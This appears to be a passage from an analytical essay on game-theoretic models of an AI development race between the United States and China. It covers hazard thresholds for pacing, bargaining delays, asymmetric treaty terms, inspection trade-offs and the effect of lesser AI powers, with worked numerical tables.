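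Suppose that a year of full-speed development by both developers raises each one's profits by about 20 per cent, so that α − β is 0.2, and that safety advances at half of full speed, so that g is 0.5. Suppose also that the hazard is a constant λ above the threshold. If both start at the threshold and pace forever, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they face no danger. If both race, their profits grow at α − β until disaster strikes. With a discount rate of r, and taking current annual profit as 1, the values of these two paths are

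pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β)), and racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is at least as good if λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β), which here means a hazard of 10 per cent a year. The discount rate cancels out. In the repeated games of the previous section, the depth of restraint depended on patience, but here it depends on the danger. (If the hazard rises during a race, patience matters again, because patient developers give more weight to the later and more dangerous years.)

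This calculation identifies only the path the two would choose together. With a constant hazard, it gives the same number as the lower cutoff, because either developer can secure the value of racing by racing. The upper cutoff comes from the choice facing a leader at the threshold whose rival will race whatever happens. By slowing to speed g, the leader gives up growth of (1 − g)α and avoids a hazard of λ. Each developer has a smaller net loss from slowing jointly, because a joint slowdown also reduces the harm from the other's progress.

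The upper cutoff therefore depends on α itself. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard reaches 15 per cent. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.4, it remains one until the hazard reaches 30 per cent. The joint comparison gives 10 per cent in both cases. The more each side's progress hurts the other, the wider the range of hazards at which both would be better off pacing but could still end up racing.

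The next table uses α = 0.3, β = 0.1 and a discount rate of 0.3, which makes pacing worth 5. The last column shows the longest time two evenly matched developers would wait for safety to catch up.

| Annual hazard | Value of joint racing | Equilibrium strategies | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | Racing | None |
| 11% | 4.8 | Racing and pacing | 3 months |
| 14% | 4.2 | Racing and pacing | 10 months |
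| 20% | 3.3 | Pacing | 19 months |

Even at a hazard of 20 per cent, the developers would race on rather than pause for two years to let safety catch up. Shared danger therefore supports restraint best if the two sides agree before their systems have got far ahead of safety.

Above the upper cutoff, a leader may slow down out of self-interest, so a treaty requiring this may have little depth. A treaty can achieve the most between the two cutoffs, where the same two powers could either race or slow down. But it would mainly have to give each side confidence that the other will slow down too.

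A developer in the lead can't bring about joint pacing just by setting an example. In one case modelled by Fudenberg and Koh, the leader starts at the threshold, slightly ahead of a rival that always races. If the leader slows down until the rival draws level and then races again, its payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The difference is only 1.5 per cent, but it is enough to make the leader race.

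Developers could also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever after any violation. As long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat works if and only if both developers prefer joint pacing to joint racing. Renegotiation could undermine it, as in Barrett's repeated game. The pacing strategy does not need this threat. If one developer pulls slightly ahead, its rival speeds up until they are level, and then both slow down again, much as in Getting-Even.

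When strategies can depend on the whole history of play, many more equilibria are possible, so Fudenberg and Koh derive an upper limit on the probability of disaster that holds in all of them. A developer can always secure the value of racing, and it can often do better by pausing and letting its rival take the lead, since the rival also wants to avoid disaster. Applying this reasoning repeatedly gives a minimum payoff that every equilibrium must provide, which rules out paths that are too dangerous. The limit depends on the time elapsed. It applies only if the developers start level at the threshold, the discount rate is above α and safety advances at more than half of full speed. The example above narrowly fails the last two conditions.

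### Hidden progress and the stakes for governments

In the model so far, each developer can see what the other has built. In practice, companies use new AI systems internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh assume that a system becomes visible, and starts to generate profits and danger, only after a fixed delay. A developer that secretly abandons pacing can build a lead during the delay, and it keeps that lead even if its rival then races too.

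Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails whatever the delay. Above the upper cutoff, it can survive any delay. In between, it survives only if the delay is short enough. In the example, the longest tolerable delay is about 13 months at a hazard of 11 per cent and about seven and a half years at 14 per cent. It also depends heavily on how much each side's progress hurts the other. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the limit at 14 per cent falls to about one year. (*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines how long the window for responding to a breach stays open.)

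Once there is a delay, joint racing is also an equilibrium at every level of hazard, although Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker test of equilibrium for this result. The danger depends on whichever system is ahead, so when the two powers are level, neither can lower it by slowing down alone, and the model has the same trap as RAND's.

Fudenberg and Koh model companies that maximise profits, and say only that they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A government would have more reason for restraint, because it would also care about the people a disaster killed, while the companies in the model lose only future profits. In the example, with a hazard of 5 per cent, an additional loss of about 12 times the current annual payoff is enough to make pacing better than racing. However, military rivalry may make a rival's progress much more harmful to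 a government than to a company, which works against restraint.

### How the size of the lead affects restraint

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) directly models two states trying to build superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds human thinking in virtually all economically relevant fields. Each state can race or pause. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe for both. A state that paused is less likely to win, but if it does, it wins safely. A "pause" in this model is therefore closer to slow and careful development than to a permanent ban.

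Four variables determine what the states do:

- The capability gap is the leader's advantage over the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, is how much worse it is to lose safely than to win safely.
- The cost of lost control is how bad a catastrophe would be, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty is officially about whether superintelligence is possible at all. In the formulas, it determines how much luck affects who wins.

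These determine which of four "worlds" the states are in. Both states pause in Safe Harmony, and both race in Preemption. In Trust, mutual pausing and mutual racing are each stable, as in a stag hunt. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it.

The next table uses their formulas to calculate the lowest cost of catastrophe at which a mutual pause is stable and the highest at which a mutual race is stable. The first row assumes that the loser gets nothing and that uncertainty is 0.1. Each later row changes one assumption.

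| Case | Mutual pause stable from | Mutual race stable up to |
|---|---|---|
| No gap | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Capability gap of 0.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Uncertainty of 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Roussel and colleagues conclude that racing dominates near parity, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. If the states are exactly level, racing against a pausing rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. With a gap of 0.1, racing raises the laggard's chance from 27 to 62 per cent. This gain is slightly larger, so it takes a worse catastrophe to make the laggard pause. With a gap of 0.3, racing would raise its chance only from 5 to 18 per cent.

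Exact parity makes a mutual pause easier to sustain than a small gap does, but it also makes a mutual race harder to escape. With a small gap, the leader will pause even while the laggard races once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds 4.3, and the laggard then does better to pause too. If the two powers are equal, neither will pause first until the harm reaches 8.9.

In this model, a race is more dangerous when luck matters less, because even a small increase in speed is likely to decide the winner. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also finds that races are usually more dangerous when small leads make victory much more likely.

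A single choice between racing and pausing leaves out the possibility that a laggard catches up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology. The most advanced version it can build is the most likely to win the contest, but also the most likely to cause a disaster. A state that has fully mastered the technology can deploy it safely. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the contest lowers the loser's payoff by e, a number below 1 that measures the enmity between the two states.

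Suppose that the two are level and one step short of mastery. If both wait, each has an even chance of losing, which costs it e/2 on average. A state could instead deploy a cautious version, which has a probability π of ending the contest, including a probability δ of doing so through a disaster. This pays only if πe/2 is greater than δ. So if

eπ ≤ 2δ,

both states can wait until they have mastered the technology, and no disaster occurs. With a π of 50 per cent and a δ of 5 per cent, losing can be at most a fifth as bad as a disaster. Two bitter enemies might therefore take the risk even if both know that a disaster would be far worse than defeat.

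When enmity is high and the laggard's technology is reasonably effective, the laggard deploys it early. Catching up then reduces the danger, because the laggard can achieve the same performance more safely. When enmity is lower, or the laggard is too far behind to have much chance of winning, it waits, and catching up increases the danger. In both this model and Roussel and colleagues', a rival slightly behind can be more dangerous than an equal, so neither gives much support to the idea that two powers are safest when one has a narrow lead.

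Making a technology safer can also weaken restraint. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with fairly low enmity, neither state uses its most advanced version when each use has a disaster risk of just over 20 per cent. If researchers reduce this risk to just under 17 per cent, both use it at every stage, and the overall chance of disaster rises. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, faster safety progress favours pacing, because a restrained developer can advance faster and so gives up less. Safety research is therefore more likely to support an agreement if it lets governments develop AI faster without danger than if it makes reckless deployment slightly less dangerous.

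### What governments believe about the danger

In these models, both sides know how dangerous the race is, but real governments act on how dangerous they believe it to be. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived danger is rising, which would make a moratorium more plausible. They cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction, and polling in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. They also point to the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and to the safety institutes that governments have set up since.

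This evidence shows growing concern, but it is little help in judging whether either government would give up a chance of supremacy. Most of the polling comes from the United States, and signing a declaration requires very little sacrifice. In July 2025, the White House published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the moratorium that the paper examines.

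Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development so that safety could catch up, and that the leaders of several other American AI companies supported the idea. But a company's support for slowing down every developer does not prove that its government agrees.

The two governments may also disagree about the danger. In the worked example, suppose one believes the hazard is 5 per cent a year and the other believes it is 20 per cent. The less worried government expects racing to be worth 6.7 and pacing only 5. By its own estimate, it can get 6.7 by racing whatever its rival does, so it will not agree to pace forever. The less worried government therefore limits how deep an agreement can go, however frightened the other one is. Abraham and colleagues make the related point that incentives favour cooperation only if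 both countries believe the danger outweighs the advantage of being first.

Before Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that worries about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda. At the summit, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

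In Roussel and colleagues' model, the country that is ahead is usually more willing to pause. At the summit, Trump was more reluctant than Xi, although the United States is generally thought to be ahead. Trump may see less danger than Xi does, or may value winning more. Xi might not accept a deep pause either, since a call for safeguards commits China to much less.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two governments had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), they would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. If their estimates of the danger differ mainly because they have seen different evidence, these talks could bring those estimates closer together.

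Talks may do less to free them from a racing equilibrium. In Boczoń and colleagues' experiments, conversation greatly increased cooperation when cooperation was comfortably an equilibrium. But in the example at the start of this section, a country that secretly intends to race gets 3 more if its rival holds back, so it has as much reason to promise restraint as a country that means it. A promise alone should therefore not reassure a suspicious rival. Abraham and colleagues likewise conclude that even countries with aligned incentives would need to verify each other's commitments reliably.

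## The view that bargaining keeps even two-power agreements shallow

Even if both governments wanted restraint and could reliably check on each other, they would still have to choose one agreement out of many, and they would rank the options differently. On this view, having only two parties makes an agreement easier to enforce but does little to settle its terms. The two powers may argue for years, or sign only the parts that neither minds.

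Something like this happened in 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban needed inspections. As Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They disagreed about other things too, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

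### Bargain first, enforce later

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that in nearly all cooperation between states, the states first bargain over terms and then have to enforce them. A repeated prisoner's dilemma describes only the enforcement, because both sides in the game already know what counts as cooperating.

Fearon's model has two possible agreements. Both states prefer either one to no agreement, but each has a different favourite. For AI, one agreement might freeze both countries' systems at their current level, which would keep the United States ahead. The other might set a common ceiling that China could still climb to. Each state holds out for its favourite until one gives way, and until then they have no agreement. They then enforce the chosen terms with a Grim threat.

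How two states bargain over two possible agreements depends on which ones they expect to hold. If neither would hold, they have no reason to negotiate seriously. If only one would, they have nothing to argue about. If both would, the state that gets its preferred agreement has better terms for as long as it lasts. More patient states can enforce more agreements, which gives them more to argue about, and they are also more willing to wait for better terms.

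Suppose that the better terms are worth D more per year than the worse ones, and that even the worse terms are worth k more per year than no agreement. With a discount rate of r, winning the argument is worth D/r. Holding out costs k a year. If the rival gives way at a rate of h per year, the benefit of holding out exactly matches the cost when

hD/r = k, or h = rk/D.

In an equilibrium with delay, each state gives way at the rate that leaves the other indifferent between giving way and holding out. Two states with the same k will therefore be deadlocked for D/(2rk) years on average. Game theorists call this a war of attrition.

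In Fearon's numerical example, where D is 1 and k is 5, the average delay is one year at a discount rate of 10 per cent. The same formula gives five years at 2 per cent. These figures are for the slowest equilibrium, and in others one side may give way at once.

Neither side gains on average by holding out, because each expects to do only as well as if it had accepted the worse terms immediately. In the example, the delay wastes about 9 per cent of the joint gain from an agreement. The percentage is the same at any discount rate, since more patient states wait longer but mind waiting less. That loss might be tolerable in a trade deal, but delay could be far worse for AI because the systems keep improving during the talks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers will no longer pause once their systems have got too far ahead of safety.

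Fearon's conclusion depends on the assumption that only two agreements are possible. Governments could set a limit on computing power at almost any level, and when each side knows what the other will accept, bargaining models with such compromises usually predict immediate agreement. Delay can still occur when each side is unsure how badly the other needs a deal. A government that can easily do without one may hold out to prove it, and if waiting does little harm, it has to hold out longer to be convincing. The theory therefore predicts that patient states will sometimes, but not always, face long delays.

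Two-party negotiations lack one deterrent to stalling that larger negotiations have. When many states negotiate, the others can threaten to go ahead without a state that holds out. Fearon points out that this risk of exclusion works much like impatience and discourages stalling, at least by states the agreement could do without. A deal between the United States and China needs both of them, so neither risks being left out.

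Fearon's main historical case is the early Cold War. In 1955, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Fearon reads this as a decision to hold out for better terms. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista thinks that most American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could have reached. Under either reading, expecting to deal with each other for decades did not bring the two powers to an early agreement.

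Similar reasoning could delay an agreement on AI. If American officials expect chip controls to hold China back and Chinese officials expect China to catch up, both have a reason to wait, even though they can't both be right.

### Unequal stakes and equal duties

The two powers may also gain different amounts from restraint. The following numbers are an illustration based on Harstad's model, not a published result. As before, a country's restraint of x lowers its own payoff by bx²/2 and raises its rival's by cx. Here b is 1 for both countries, while c is 1 for a worried country and 0.4 for a less worried one, which benefits less from its rival's restraint.

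If a treaty requires the same level of restraint, x, from both countries, the less worried one gets 0.4x − x²/2. It does best when x is 0.4 and breaks even at 0.8. The worried country gets x − x²/2 and does best when x is 1. Between 0.4 and 0.8, further restraint helps the worried country but reduces the other's gain.

Under a Grim threat, the condition for keeping a promise is the same as before. For the less worried country, it becomes

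x²/2 ≤ 0.4δx, or x ≤ 0.8δ.

When both countries had equal stakes, a discount factor of 0.5 was enough to sustain the first-best level of restraint. With unequal stakes, the same discount factor supports a restraint of only 0.4, and equal duties cannot exceed 0.8 however patient the countries are.

Fearon's effect appears here too. At a discount factor of 0.5, the most restraint the two countries can enforce is also the level the less worried country prefers, so they have nothing to argue about. At 0.9, they can enforce any level up to 0.72 and can argue about every level between 0.4 and 0.72.

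Equal duties are also inefficient. The combined payoff is highest when the worried country restrains itself by 0.4 and the less worried country restrains itself by 1, because the less worried country's restraint does more good. But without compensation, this would leave the less worried country with a payoff of −0.34.

| Agreement | Restraint: worried country | Restraint: less worried country | Payoff: worried country | Payoff: less worried country | Discount factor needed |
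|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal duties, at the less worried country's favourite level | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| Equal duties, at its break-even level | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0 | 1 |
| Unequal duties | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| First best, with a payment of 0.5 each round | 0.4 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.76 |

If the worried country accepts a somewhat heavier duty, the other can take on more too, and both are better off than with equal duties of 0.4. If the worried country pays the other 0.5 in each round, they can go further and reach the first best, and both are still better off than with equal duties. The deeper agreements require more patience because the country with less to gain has to do more.

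So this objection mostly concerns treaties that treat both sides alike. An article in War on the Rocks urges the United States to explore arms control agreements with asymmetric terms. But if one side pays the other, they also have to bargain over the size of the payment. In the example, any payment between 0.34 and 0.92 per round would leave both better off than no agreement.

### Why good compliance can mislead

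An optimist might reply that states usually keep their treaties, so two powers could safely sign a demanding one. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that it is reasonable to assume states generally tend to comply, because governments don't have time to reconsider every commitment and an official who wants to break a rule has to persuade colleagues who are used to following it. They admit that nobody can prove this assumption statistically, but think the same is true of the rival assumption that states break treaties whenever it suits them.

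Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, object that states choose which treaties to sign. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less without making more mistakes, because it has switched to easier music. If governments sign only treaties that require what they would have done anyway, they will comply almost perfectly without any enforcement.

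Downs and colleagues give an example with only two countries, each of which would impose tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs a threat of two rounds of retaliation. Even with a discount factor of 0.95, a threat to retaliate forever can't support a cut of more than 37 per cent. In Harstad's model, two countries that patient could sustain the first best. The tariff example differs because the temptation to cheat rises much faster than the benefits as the cuts get deeper. Two patient parties can therefore be stuck with a shallow treaty if the payoffs are unfavourable.

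Their evidence from arms control also supports this view. The 1979 SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Later agreements made real cuts, but Downs and colleagues hesitate to count them as deep, because the Soviet system was collapsing and might have cut its arsenal anyway.

Chayes and Chayes had already conceded that complying with a treaty is different from solving the problem it addresses. Members of the whaling convention kept within their quotas, but the quotas were too high and the whale population crashed. Their better argument is that negotiations can change what governments want. Officials from many agencies have to work out a common position, and may discover interests they had overlooked. If so, a shallow first agreement on AI could lead to a deeper one. But the two governments' compliance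 with the shallow agreement would be poor evidence that they would comply with the deeper one.

Fearon doubts that weak enforcement explains all shallow treaties. If only fear of cheating kept governments from a much better agreement, they should be working hard on ways to detect cheating. In 1955, the United States proposed that each superpower let the other photograph its territory from the air. According to Fearon, Dulles supported the idea mainly to deflect public pressure for arms control while the United States continued an arms race it was winning.

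### When an agreement shifts power

An agreement can also change how strong each side will be when they next negotiate. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows when this makes a peaceful bargain impossible even if each side knows everything about the other. An AI race is similar to war if a country can use it to secure a share of future benefits, with some harm to both sides.

Suppose a race would destroy 20 per cent of what the two powers are competing for. The leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning today, but under a common ceiling its rival would catch up and each would have an even chance. By racing now, the leader can expect 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent of the original value. If it accepts the ceiling, the rival could later expect 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent, from racing. The rival would then demand at least that much, leaving the leader with at most 60 per cent, so the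 leader races now.

The rival would gladly promise to accept less, since a race now would leave it with only 16 per cent. But nothing would hold it to that promise once it had caught up. For patient states, bargaining breaks down if

s(1 − d) > d,

where s is the fall in the leader's chance of winning and d is the share of the value that a race would destroy. More generally, it breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the whole surplus that the two sides would gain by avoiding conflict.

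With a d of 20 per cent, a fall of more than 25 percentage points is enough. With a d of 40 per cent, the fall must be 67 points. If a race would destroy half of the value or more, no shift in power is large enough. Shared danger therefore weakens this objection considerably, if both governments recognise the danger.

States can also bargain over things that are themselves sources of power, such as a strategic border region. Each concession strengthens the rival and brings new demands, but Fearon showed in 1996 that this need not lead to war if each one shifts power only slightly. In Powell's version, fighting becomes certain only when a single concession shifts power by at least d/(1 − d), which is again 25 points if d is 20 per cent. It may therefore be safer to make large concessions gradually.

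### Inspections that reveal too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why two rivals often don't accept enough inspection to reassure each other, even when both would save money and avoid danger by not racing. Inspectors who look for forbidden weapons may also learn where a country is weak, and their government might use this knowledge in a war or an arms race.

In their model, inspections must be thorough enough to make cheating unattractive, but reveal too little for the inspecting side to prefer breaking the agreement and exploiting what it has learned. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, no agreement is possible. If inspections reveal only whether a country is complying, an agreement is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a violation leaves the victim no worse off than it would be without the agreement,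 because it can respond just as quickly.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in negotiations between the world wars. Large warships took years to build, and foreign spies could see them, so the great powers could limit them without inspections. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so limits on aircraft would have required inspections. Britain refused these, partly because they would have exposed how few war supplies it had.

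In the 1980s, the United States proposed letting American and Soviet inspectors visit any missile site at any time, then realised it could not accept this itself. The two sides eventually agreed on narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor could recognise a banned type of missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

These cases show that the trade-off can block an agreement, but not that it is usually the main obstacle. Coe and Vaynman argue that even a government that wants to stay ahead should prefer an agreement that keeps it ahead at a lower cost. Fearon's account of Dulles suggests that a government may still refuse such an agreement because it expects that racing for longer will get it terms its rival would not accept today.

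Daley applies their argument to AI. To check that a company in China or the United States has kept a training run below an agreed size, inspectors might want to know how many chips the company has, how they are connected and how heavily it uses them. The same data could reveal how quickly the country can mobilise computing power and which sites do military work. Better AI tools would help inspectors spot violations, but also let them infer more secrets from the same data. A government could therefore become less willing to accept monitoring as the tools improve.

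Daley suggests designing the monitoring so that the inspected country can verify what inspectors collect and pass on. Chips might produce cryptographic proof that their owners had respected a limit, without disclosing what the owners had trained. It is uncertain whether such methods could withstand a hostile state. Without them, the two powers might limit only what they can safely observe, such as large data centres, and leave out much of what makes an AI system dangerous.

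### What the two powers would have to settle

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, which wants those restrictions loosened. Access to chips is therefore an obvious form of compensation, but it isn't clear which country should compensate the other. The United States seemed less worried than China at September's summit, and it may also gain less from its rival's restraint because China is behind. In the worked example, the less worried country should restrain itself more and receive compensation. By that reasoning, China should compensate the United States rather than receive looser chip restrictions as compensation.

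China could argue that it would lose more from a freeze, because it would give up its chance to catch up. The United States should then compensate China, and more chips would be a natural choice. But chips would also make China more powerful, and an American government might fear that China would accept them, catch up and then demand better terms or resume the race. Powell's result suggests releasing the chips in small batches, each conditional on China's continued restraint. Renting China computing power in data centres outside China might be safer still, since the owners could cut off access after a violation.

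Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, raise another problem of unequal duties. Chinese companies rely on them more than the leading American companies do, so a ban on releasing powerful ones would burden China more, even though it applied equally to both countries. Without a ban, either side's companies could spread capabilities that the treaty was meant to contain. Nobody can recall a model after its release, so the violator could not make amends just by pausing for a while, as it does in Getting-Even. China might accept a ban in return for chips, since combining several issues in one negotiation makes such trades easier.

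The hardest issue to settle is the American lead. A freeze at current levels would preserve it, while a common ceiling would let China close the gap. A compromise could let China advance part of the way, but the two governments would have to agree on how far behind China is. A country that expects to win outright is unlikely to accept any of these terms. Daley notes that if a large enough lead would bring a lasting and decisive advantage, the leading country has no incentive even to accept monitoring that would warn its rival.

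A temporary freeze might be easier to negotiate than a permanent one. In Fearon's model, states settle more quickly when an agreement will matter for less time, because they gain less by holding out for better terms. The two powers could agree to a pause of a year or two and renew it if both were satisfied. But each would have a reason to stockpile chips and prepare for the pause to end, and every renewal could reopen the argument over terms.

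## The view that lesser AI powers bring the shallow-treaty problem back

Even if the United States and China settled all of these terms, a pause between them would not bind other countries. Some of these are *lesser AI powers*, meaning that they can train advanced models or host large computing clusters. During a pause, customers, investors and researchers would have a reason to move there, and these countries could gradually close the gap with the two leaders. On this view, the two leaders still face the ordinary treaty problem, because a pause that excludes the lesser powers can't last, and one that includes them needs terms weak enough for the most reluctant of them to sign.

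In Harstad's version of the participation game, which has a limit of three members, three equal countries can all join and reach the first best. The next table applies the same formulas to larger numbers of equal countries to show how much damage the extra countries do when only three join. Every figure is a percentage of the first best.

| Countries | Restraint by each member | Restraint by all countries | Gain from cooperation |
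|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 67% | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 50% | 30% | 45% |
| 10 | 22% | 7% | 12% |

A fourth country is enough to halve total restraint as a share of the first best. Part of that decline occurs because the first best requires more restraint when there are more countries to protect. Each member still restrains itself by 2c/b in every row, and this becomes a smaller share of the first best only because the first best rises. A government that mainly wants its chief rival to hold back may not mind. The table also treats each added country as another United States or China, although no lesser AI power is equivalent to either.

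### A third country that would rather stay out

Suppose that a third country joins Barrett's two-country example, in which each restrained country is worth 3 to everyone and restraint costs 4. Barrett's formulas then give these payoffs:

| Who restrains itself | Payoff to each of the pair | Payoff to the third country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The pair | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| All three | 5 | 5 | 15 |

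The pair still cooperates because either member's payoff would fall from 2 to 0 if it left. The third country would lose 1 by joining, so it stays out. The pair's restraint is as deep as before, but the agreement is not as broad, and a third of the possible gain is lost.

The pair could announce that it will restrain itself only if the third country does too. If the third country believed this, it would join, because it would get 5 by joining and 0 by staying out. But each member of the pair gets 2 by restraining itself without the third country, so the threat isn't credible.

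Barrett compares deciding whether to join a treaty to the game of chicken, because each country wants to be the one that stays out. If countries decide in turn, the early ones refuse and the last two have to sign. The United States and China would struggle to stay out this way, since a treaty missing either of them would achieve little. A lesser power can refuse early and wait for them to sign.

The example has so far assumed that the third country's gain does not harm the pair. In AI it might, because a country that overtook both powers could gain a military or commercial advantage over them. Suppose each of the pair loses f points for every point by which the third country comes out ahead of it. If only the pair holds back, the third country is 4 points ahead, so each of the pair gets 2 − 4f. They still prefer their agreement to none if f is less than one half. If f is larger, they would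 rather race each other than let the third country pass them.

The pair would resume the race if the third country stayed out. This would end the pact, but it also makes their threat credible, so the third country does better to join and get 5. Barrett's algebra gives a similar result, since all countries sign only if the remaining members would give up on restraint when one of them left. For the three-country treaty to be stable, the third country must also be unwilling to hold back with only one of the pair. Rivalry with an outsider can therefore either destroy a two-power agreement or bring the outsider into it. Recruiting members this way would be dangerous, because carrying out the threat means restarting the race that the treaty was meant to stop.

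The two powers may also fear different outsiders. An American ally that reached the frontier might worry Washington very little and Beijing a great deal. If f is 0 for the United States and 0.6 for China, the two-power agreement is worth 2 to the United States and −0.4 to China, so China won't sign it. The power that feels more threatened by outside countries then determines how broad the agreement has to be.

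### Small countries and two kinds of danger

To see what happens when countries differ in size, suppose that the United States and China each cause one unit of danger and that five lesser powers each cause a tenth of a unit. (These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate.)

If dangers add up, as they do for carbon dioxide, the total is 2.5 units and a two-power pause covers 2 of them, or 80 per cent. Even if the other five powers responded by doubling their activity, total danger would still fall by 60 per cent. All five would have to increase their activity fivefold to cancel the benefit. Everyday accidents and crimes involving AI may work roughly like this, because each additional system in use adds some risk.

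The danger of losing control of AI may instead depend on how capable the most advanced system is. In that case, the five lesser powers add nothing to the danger at first, because their systems are weaker than those the two leaders already have. A pause by the two leaders is enough until one of the five catches up to the level at which they paused. If that country continues past that level, it can undo the pause by itself, even though it is only a tenth of the size of either leader.

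A pause of this kind mainly gives the two powers time before other countries catch up. A country that is L years of progress behind, and advances at a fraction v of the leaders' former speed, reaches the frontier after L/v years. If it starts two years behind and advances at half that speed, it needs four years. If the two powers slow it to a quarter of that speed by withholding chips, it needs eight.

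In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) judge that a pact between the two powers without global enforcement would probably fail within a couple of years, when the next closest developer caught up. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a country with a tenth of the computation used for the leaders' best systems could match those systems after about two years, if it had access to the better algorithms.

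The risk of being overtaken also affects what the two powers can enforce between themselves. Suppose their agreement becomes worthless once an outsider reaches the frontier, and the probability of that happening each year is p. A discount factor of 0.95 then falls to 0.95(1 − p). Full depth requires a factor of only 0.5, so the pair can sustain it if p is at most 47 per cent. An outsider that is still far behind therefore limits how long the pact will last much more than how deep it can be.

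The calculation assumes that nobody knows when the outsider will arrive. In a prisoner's dilemma, if both powers could predict the date, neither would have a reason to hold back in the last round before it. Knowing this, they would also have no reason to hold back in the round before that, and so on back to the first round, so the agreement would fail from the start. If the shared danger is large enough to turn the game into a stag hunt, the agreement can survive a known end date, because each power prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

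### Adding teams to a race

Lesser powers might also make the race itself more reckless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) is an early model of this, in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is their enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Cutting safety can easily decide the race when µ is small, but capability matters more when µ is large.

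Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now faces an extra risk of ε. The two effects balance when

se/µ = 1/n, or s = µ/(en),

up to a maximum of 1. As the number of teams grows, each is less likely to be the one whose carelessness causes the disaster, so it gives less weight to the danger.

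The next table applies their formulas with an enmity of 1, which makes losing as bad as a disaster. Each team knows every team's capabilities in the public case, but only its own in the private case.

| Teams | Unknown, µ = 1 | Public, µ = 1 | Public, µ = 10 | Private, µ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 10% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 14% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 22% | 0.5% |
| 7 | 86% | 88% | 29% | 1.0% |

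When capabilities are unknown or public, adding teams usually increases the danger and never reduces it. The last column shows that adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. But more rivals also lead moderately weak teams to cut corners, so the danger is higher with seven teams than with five.

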